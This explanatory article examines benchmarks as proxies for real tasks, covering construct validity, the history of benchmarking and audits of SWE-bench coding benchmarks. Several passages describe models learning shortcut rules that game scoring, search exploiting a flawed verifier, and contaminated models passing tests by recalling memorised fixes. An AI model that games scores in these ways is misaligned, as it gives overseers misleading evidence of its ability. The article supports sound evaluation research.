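# Benchmarks as proxies for the tasks they stand for, and how evaluation choices shape what AI models learn

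## What a benchmark is and what it stands for

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. The items may be photographs to label, school mathematics problems, exam questions or faults in real software to fix. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, which are programs that get their behaviour mostly from data rather than from hand-written instructions.

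Hardly anyone cares how a program does on those particular photographs. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) observe in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that benchmarks stand in for larger problems that a field has agreed to treat as important. A score is therefore a proxy, which people measure in place of performance on the intended task, whatever they want the model to do in real use. We can call a model's performance on the intended task T and its benchmark score S. People want a high T, but S is the number they can compute, and developers use it to guide how they train, adjust and choose their models. Any difference between the benchmark and the task can then affect what the model learns.

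### Training, testing and grading

Machine learning normally starts by splitting a collection of examples into training data and test data. The model learns from the training data, and the test data serve only to measure the result, for the same reason that teachers don't hand out the exam in advance. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its most common version. The score is the share of test digits that a model identifies correctly.

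Splitting the data into training and test sets also involves a choice. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, recounts that in the government data behind MNIST, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting, so models are no longer tested on a group of writers missing from their training data. This made the problem easier and arguably turned it into a different one.

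Each test digit is an item. The scoring rule sets how answers turn into points, and the grader, which can be a program, a second AI model or a person, applies that rule. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the three kinds of grader in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). Programs are cheap and consistent but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. AI graders can handle open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human judgement. Human experts are slow and expensive but remain the standard for calibrating AI graders.

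Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader can therefore be part of training as well as the final evaluation. Pretraining on web text also makes it harder to keep test data separate from training data because, as Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, evaluators neither know nor control what data the model has trained on.

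### From DARPA to ImageNet

The practice of ranking programs on shared test data grew out of distrust. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of relying on glamour and deceit. He wrote of the typical project, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." According to *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary by Liberman (2010), most American researchers then retreated to very limited problems or avoided the field. Jelinek's speech group at IBM continued its work, comparing algorithms on fixed training and test material with an automatic measure of success.

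Charles Wayne adopted that method in 1986 for a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. Every participating laboratory used the same data and the same automatic scoring. Many researchers complained that it felt like being back in kindergarten. But newcomers could now join without first inventing a problem of their own, and funders could see gradual progress. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Researchers now improved a system by repeatedly changing it and checking the score.

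One product of the programme was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, first released on CD-ROM in 1988. The speakers were mainly employees of Texas Instruments. Seventy per cent were men, and the documentation lists 578 of the 630 as white. Anyone who used TIMIT to work on speech recognition was therefore working on recognising these people reading set sentences. The US standards agency NIST, which curated the programme's speech data, still runs shared tests. In July 2026 it announced a programme that evaluates models on data withheld from their developers.

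The same arrangement changed the direction of computer vision. From 2010 the ImageNet challenge gave every team about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and scored the entries on the same held-out images. The first winners combined hand-designed descriptions of image features with an older statistical method, the support vector machine. In 2012 a team called SuperVision entered a deep neural network, a model with many layers of simple units that learns its own features from the pixels. *Deep Image* (2015) gives its error rate as 16.42% and the runner-up's as 26.17%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records that the winning error had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person, and that the organisers retired the classification contest.

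*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that several rival families of methods, including support vector machines, declined quickly around 2014 partly because popular benchmarks suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. A simpler explanation is that deep learning worked better. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to distinguish using benchmarks that favour one kind of method.

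### What the items and the scoring rule decide

Choosing a benchmark's items and scoring rule requires a view of what the task is. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 118 are dog breeds and three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Computer vision researchers at the time wanted to make progress on telling many similar classes apart, so the list differs from one meant to cover what a vision system should recognise.

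The organisers of the ImageNet challenge could afford only one label per image, so a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a model that answered "apple" would unfairly be marked wrong. They therefore let each model name five objects and counted the answer as correct if any of the five matched the label. They also tried a rule under which mistaking one dog breed for another was penalised less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, reports that all the rules they tried ranked the entries in the same order, so they kept the simplest, which treated all mistakes as equally bad.

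*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies these parts in GSM8K, a math benchmark from the AI company OpenAI. The ability being tested is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is exact match, which means the final answer has to be identical to the stored one. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The question is how many clips she sold altogether, and the answer is 72.

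For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had human writers produce 8,500 word problems, about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary calculation, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. These sensible decisions all narrow "mathematical reasoning", leaving only the kind that is posed in short stories, needs hardly any algebra and no proof, and ends in a number.

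Exact-match scoring further narrows what the benchmark measures, because it checks only the final answer. A solution that mistakenly puts 24 clips in April and 48 in May, instead of the reverse, still gets full marks because the total is 72. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions do reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. A strict match would also fail a correct solution that ends in "six dozen". Bean and colleagues nevertheless found that 81.3% of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed used exact match, at least in part.

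S has a simple formula. Take a benchmark of n items, where $x_i$ is an item and $y_i$ its stored answer. Let f be the model and g the scoring rule, which awards between 0 and 1 points:

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

T has no such formula, because real use has no list of items and often no agreed answers. An intermediate quantity is the average score the model would get on all the items of the same kind that someone might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) calls this generalized accuracy, to distinguish it from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for a score to estimate it well: the test items must be independent of the model (so nobody may train on them), they must be independent random draws from one population,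 and there must be enough of them.

Those conditions let a reader draw conclusions from the score only about other problems like GSM8K's. A million more word problems about clips would make S more precise but would not show whether the model can sort out a household's accounts. Extending the conclusion from the items to the intended task depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about that task.

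The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic reports a case from a customer-service benchmark for agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps with software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking, found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the one the benchmark's writers had in mind. It failed the item. (An airline might side with the grader, which is a reminder that T depends on whose task it is.)

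### The argument in five premises

If benchmarks only measured models, a mismatch between S and T would be a problem for whoever reads the scores. The larger worry is that the mismatch gets into the models. The argument starts from four premises:

1. A benchmark contains a simplified picture of the intended task, and the picture leaves things out.
2. Developers train, tune and select models in ways that push S up.
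3. Where S and T come apart, a rule that nobody intended can score as well as the intended one, or better.
4. Training picks among the available rules by how easily the model can learn them and how well they score. The designers' intentions count only so far as the items and the scoring rule express them.

So models tend to learn the benchmark's version of the task. One more premise connects this to security:

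5. The resulting errors are systematic. The same kind of input brings out the same error again and again, so other people can find it and use it.

It follows that choices about evaluation affect how easily someone can manipulate a model once it is in use.

Suppose a test consists entirely of problems like the one about Natalia's clips, where every number in the text matters to the answer. A model might learn to work out which facts in a story are relevant, or it might learn to combine every number it finds, guided by cue words such as "half" and "altogether". Both rules give 72, and both could earn the same S on the full test, but combining every number may well be easier to learn. If the problem also says that five of the friends paid by card, the model that combines every number gets it wrong, and it will tend to fail on any story with an irrelevant number. If a company used this model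 to check invoices, a supplier who noticed the pattern could add an irrelevant figure wherever the resulting error would benefit the supplier, and the trick should work on every copy of the model. If the model instead made random errors at the same overall rate, the supplier could not plan around them.

Some of the premises are more secure than others. It is hard to dispute that benchmarks leave things out. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities to a museum in a Sesame Street book that promises to show everything in the world and has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you. How much the omissions matter depends on the task. *Datasets* considers it reasonable to deploy a digit reader trained on MNIST without changes, but much less reasonable to do the same with an image classifier trained on the ImageNet challenge. The argument depends mainly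 on premises 3 and 4, which are that a simpler rule exists for a given benchmark and that training actually finds it. Whether they hold is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

Anthropic describes the pressure in premise 2 when it warns engineers that "One-sided evals create one-sided optimization" ("evals" are evaluations). If a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, an agent that searches every time gets full marks.

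Cobbe and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K itself. They trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They then had the first model write many solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. With their smaller models, results improved as the number of candidates rose to 400, and then got worse. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, which a wide enough search will find. Picking the top-rated answer from enough candidates was sufficient to cause this, without an adversary or any further training during the search. This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide to its target once people optimise it.

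The main objection is that benchmarks have driven decades of real progress. Liberman credits them with the many small gains that made speech recognition and machine translation usable. Freiesleben and Zezulka add the example of protein-structure models, which did so well on a shared challenge that their makers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", accepts the usual criticisms but argues that benchmarks worked because the ranking of models tends to carry over to new data even when the scores do not.

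## When a score supports a claim about the task

The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing, which has the same problem as benchmarking. Testers can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they write test items and add up points. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test, and construct validity was its main innovation. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

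A construct is an attribute that a tester assumes the answers reflect. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks only wants to know whether the score predicts good work, so the employer can compare scores with later performance and doesn't need a construct. Construct validity matters when no such check is fully adequate and the tester still wants to say what the test measures.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship of this kind.) Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition instead. More data can help decide between the two. In the example, X also correlates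 at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition theory hard to maintain.

To claim that GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, researchers likewise need to rule out other explanations for a high score. The model may have seen the problems before, or it may be combining numbers based on cue words.

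Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, rather than of the test. They write the structure as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where M is the measured performance, A the additional assumptions and I the conclusion. In practice, a researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against them, and then cuts the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting models, shows why the conclusion matters. Engineers can use its scores to see whether their methods are improving. A policymaker choosing a forecasting model has to assume in addition that the scores reflect the consequences of decisions made with the forecasts. One score may be good enough for the engineers and not for the policymaker.

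### Six kinds of validity

Face validity, which means that a test appears to measure what it is meant to, is the weakest kind of support. BBQ, a benchmark examined in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tests for social bias. In one question, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", and a model that picks John appears to be relying on a stereotype, so the test looks right. But a test can look right without being valid, and some valid measures don't look right. Cronbach and Meehl point out, for example, that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness.

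A benchmark has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the construct. GLUE is a collection of English-language tests that its creators presented as a measure of general language understanding. According to Raji et al., GLUE's creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing and awkward data formats. The final collection had no tests of pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The benchmarks of a whole field can also have gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities relevant to the European Union's AI Act. It found that 61.6% of the coverage concerned the tendency to make things up and none concerned evading human oversight.

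Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real conditions. In τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents, a language model plays the customer. Caban describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite. Testing with them underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

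The block test is about predictive validity, which is whether a score predicts performance elsewhere. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Convergent and discriminant validity depend on comparisons between tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains them with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. This agreement is called convergent validity. But if MATH scores correlate just as closely with scores on a geography quiz, MATH lacks discriminant validity, and its agreement with FrontierMath is no evidence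 of a specifically mathematical ability.

### Repeatable scores and correct answers

A score can be repeatable without being valid. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) put reliability and validity at opposite ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Getting the same score from two runs of one benchmark is therefore evidence only of reliability.

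Caban applies this to graders. If a panel agrees perfectly about conversations between an agent and an unrealistic simulated customer, it has produced "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing". Multiple-choice benchmarks can be an extreme case, because a model can consistently do well on some of them without reading the questions.

Label accuracy, meaning whether the stored answers are right and the grader applies them properly, is a separate matter. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Audits of coding benchmarks have also found many faults. Such errors reduce validity, but removing them doesn't guarantee it, since the ImageNet challenge would still have its long list of dog breeds even if every label were correct.

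### What the creators of benchmarks provide

Bean and colleagues checked how often people who publish benchmarks address any of this. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

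Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which is common for concepts like harmlessness. So about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) shows why definitions matter, using the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurately a model will calculate in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how its mathematics resembles a person's. They need different tests, so someone has to choose a definition before writing the items.

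Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request in plain English into a working database query. Another 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as answering questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Exact matching, the usual scoring rule, favours tasks with one short correct answer. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and without them a reader can't easily tell a small lead from noise. Of the articles, 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

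These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that score on this version of kappa corresponds to two reviewers giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Any one figure could plausibly be off by several percentage points, but an error of that size would not turn "fewer than 10%" into a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of those that model developers advertise most.

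A missing argument for validity doesn't show that a benchmark is invalid, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless. Bean and colleagues themselves consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They object to treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because some of its difficulty comes from reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has measured how much.

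### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

It is easier to establish whether a benchmark's creators offer evidence than whether the benchmark measures what they say it does. Campbell and Fiske proposed testing the second point by measuring several traits with several methods and correlating all the results. They reasoned that every test combines a trait with a method, so two tests can correlate because they share either one. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy ratings apparently reflected something about being rated by classmates, such as general popularity, more than courtesy.

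Desai and colleagues adapted this method to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same concept label. They dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between models and another four that had formatting problems, which left 48. For each pair of benchmarks, they ranked the models on both and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

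Capability benchmarks with the same label produced similar rankings, so they passed the convergent test. They largely failed the discriminant test, because a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark. Only summarisation rankings were distinct from the others. Safety benchmarks did poorly on the convergent test, as many pairs of rankings within bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were unrelated or even reversed.

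The researchers repeated the comparison at the level of individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then tested how well both statistical models predicted answers that had been held back, using AUC, the probability that a prediction rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, but by 0.062 for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, which tests whether a model turns down harmless requests. One would hope for a larger gain on the refusal pairs, since researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch a failing that refusal benchmarks miss.

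Using the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues also estimated how much two benchmarks' similarity depended on sharing a concept and how much on sharing a format. The formats were multiple choice, written answers checked by exact match, and written answers graded by an AI. Format had a coefficient of 0.275 and concept 0.138. When they distinguished only between AI-graded benchmarks and all the others, format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. One multiple-choice test of refusal, for example, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the AI-graded tests of refusal. The analysis covers only three concepts, so the exact ratio may not carry over to others. But a developer who sees a model improve on five multiple-choice benchmarks has less evidence than five independent tests would provide.

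The researchers then found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In the gym question, the answer "John" may reflect a stereotype, or just a misreading of the text, which doesn't say who is strong. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, and some of the progress it shows may be progress in careful reading.

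Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, and a label like "bias" may cover several things that a model can get right or wrong independently. In that case, each benchmark could be sound, but it would be a mistake to report any one of them as the measure of bias.

### General ability and scores that rise together

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general model ability, which might raise scores on many benchmarks at once and make the concepts harder to tell apart. Whether such an ability exists also matters for the best-known criticism of broad benchmarks, Raji and colleagues' argument that no benchmark made from a fixed dataset can measure a general capability such as understanding language or recognising objects.

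Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-defined tasks, and they leave artificial general intelligence aside. They object to inferring general language understanding from a good score on GLUE, because every dataset, however large, is finite and reflects where it came from and who chose it. Location data for the 2011 version of ImageNet put 45% of the images in the United States and only about 1% each in China and India. If its creators had searched in Hindi instead of English, their pictures of weddings and spices would have been very different.

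Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If a model's rank in mathematics is a fair guide to its rank in coding, both benchmarks seem to measure something broader than performance on their own items.

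Researchers often summarise such patterns with a principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. How much it captures depends heavily on what goes in:

- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90% for five well-known benchmarks and 19 models.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* uses the related method of factor analysis and reports 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models.
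- *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for Epoch AI's more varied collection.
- *CogBattery* reports 39% for a set of cognitive tasks and 54 models.

The highest and lowest figures come from very different material. The 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) comes from exam-style tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Even among tests of this kind, HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge that was not among the five tests. Some correlations in that comparison, however, were calculated from as few as five models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats its own high figure partly as a weakness of current testing, because it suggests many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

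One candidate for that common thing is sheer size. In *CogBattery* (2026), the main component has a correlation of 0.797 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside it. Kearns tried to separate size, ability and measurement error with what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. In simplified form:

$$x_i = L f_i + e_i, \qquad f_i = w \log n_i + u_i$$

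Here $x_i$ is the list of model i's scores, rescaled because scores flatten out near 0 and 100%. The model's abilities are $f_i$, L is how much each task depends on each ability, and $e_i$ is measurement error. In the second equation, $n_i$ is the parameter count, w is how much each ability grows with size, and $u_i$ is the part of the abilities that size doesn't explain.

Kearns used results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis, without the rescaling or the size term, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor correlated moderately with model size, and Kearns concludes that the general ability it supposedly measures is best explained as a proxy for scale. In the structured model, three smaller factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared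 variation. The first roughly covers counting and simple parsing, the second sarcasm and common-sense judgement, and the third keeping track of things over many steps.

The thesis's own results leave room for doubt. A version with the rescaling but no size term produced almost the same three factors, so the rescaling, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of why scores rise together.

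Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) offers two explanations for the rest. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, borderline-significant component, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched what Anthropic was thought to be working on at the time. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

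Combining benchmarks into an index can't show which of these explanations is right either. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that each model has a single capability number. This helps compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, but a specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

Raji and colleagues are right that a high score on one dataset doesn't establish a general capability. A correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from different years inflates such correlations, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything. Scores should therefore be less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month. They still carry some information beyond the benchmark's own items, and how much depends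 on which models and tasks are being compared.

Correlations between benchmarks also do not reveal weaknesses that all the models share. Suppose every model on the market adds up irrelevant numbers, as in the example of the friends who paid by card. If no benchmark contains irrelevant numbers, the models can still differ in arithmetic and reading, and can rank in the same order on every benchmark. The company that uses one of these models to check invoices would discover the fault only by testing it on invoices.

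## A worked case: coding benchmarks and real software work

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Researchers have since filtered it, audited it, replaced it and compared its results with working programmers' judgments, so we can follow this proxy from when it was built to when it was retired.

### From an issue to an item

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users report a project's faults as issues. Someone with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Pull requests often include tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result.

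SWE-bench uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set come from the original pull request, fail on the old code, and should pass once the fault is gone. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the original fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

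This works well when the tests match the issue. One user reported that `kernS`, a function in the algebra library SymPy, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test runs `kernS` on that same expression and checks the answer, so any correct fix should pass. But programmers usually write such tests to check their own fix, and have no reason to allow for others. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that requires the exact wording of a warning message, which the developers had settled on in a discussion that the model couldn't see.

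OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed any item that received even one rating of 2 or 3 or had another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Its GPT-4o model's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible items, not just hard ones.

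The screening also favoured small bugs with clear descriptions. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the bugs in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. They examined 40 of the 85 items that none of the five leading submissions had solved, judged 14 of those 40 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's items were still faulty.

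### Tests that reject correct fixes

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the items. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these items, 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of the code that the issue didn't mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the issue didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

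One item of the first kind comes from Pylint, a set of tools for checking Python code. A user filed an issue complaining that its tool for drawing program diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. For a variable declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, and the test file begins by importing a function with that name. If a model corrects the diagrams with a differently named function, or with no new function, its patch fails at the import, before any test checks a diagram.

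An item from SymPy has the other main flaw. Its pull request fixed three separate issues in one function, but the item's description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 items it examined, so at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. That is well above Brand and Denain's estimate. If no model could pass those 82 items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. A model close to that limit could improve much further only by passing tests whose requirements it had no fair way of knowing.

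### Answers the models had already seen

Some models did pass such tests. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 items that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one Django item, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and the release notes are public.

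This is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns on each item trying to get three other models to reproduce what they had memorized. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Given only an item's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers. These examples show that all three models had been trained on some of the items. Because OpenAI chose them as strong examples, they don't show how many items were affected or how much this raised the models' scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a broader comparison by Liang and colleagues, in which models reproduced file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53%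 for code outside it.

Contamination and faulty tests are separate problems. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, a brand-new item can have weak tests, and an item with good tests can have its solution in the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, though, the faulty tests made the effect of contamination worse. A model that fixes the Django issue but uses a different parameter name fails, while a model that reproduces the name from release notes in its training data passes. Recalling what the project did therefore earns a higher score than fixing the fault, as premise 3 describes.

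### The successor and its arithmetic

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, in which its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, had launched Pro five months earlier and presented it as more realistic and more resistant to contamination (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Pro's public part has 731 items in several programming languages, each with requirements written by people.

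The best score on Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious items. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 items (27.4% of the benchmark) being classed as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged item, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). In one case, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual items, so nobody outside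 the company can check them.

If 30% of the items are broken, a score of 80.3% needs explaining. Let b be the share of broken items and S the score. Even a model that passed every sound item must have passed at least this fraction of the broken ones:

$$p \ge \frac{S-(1-b)}{b} = \frac{0.803-0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.34$$

So the best model passed at least a third of the broken items, and more if it failed any of the sound ones. That minimum becomes 28% with the agents' count of broken items and 42% with the engineers' count.

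Some broken items are easy to pass because their tests are too lax. One task in Pro asks for a new cache, which keeps data ready for reuse, but its tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. Lax tests can't fully explain the best model's score, however. The agents gave them as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, but on the agents' count there are 7.7 points to explain. For the engineers, the figures are 9.4% and 14.4 points. The best model must therefore also have passed some items whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading.

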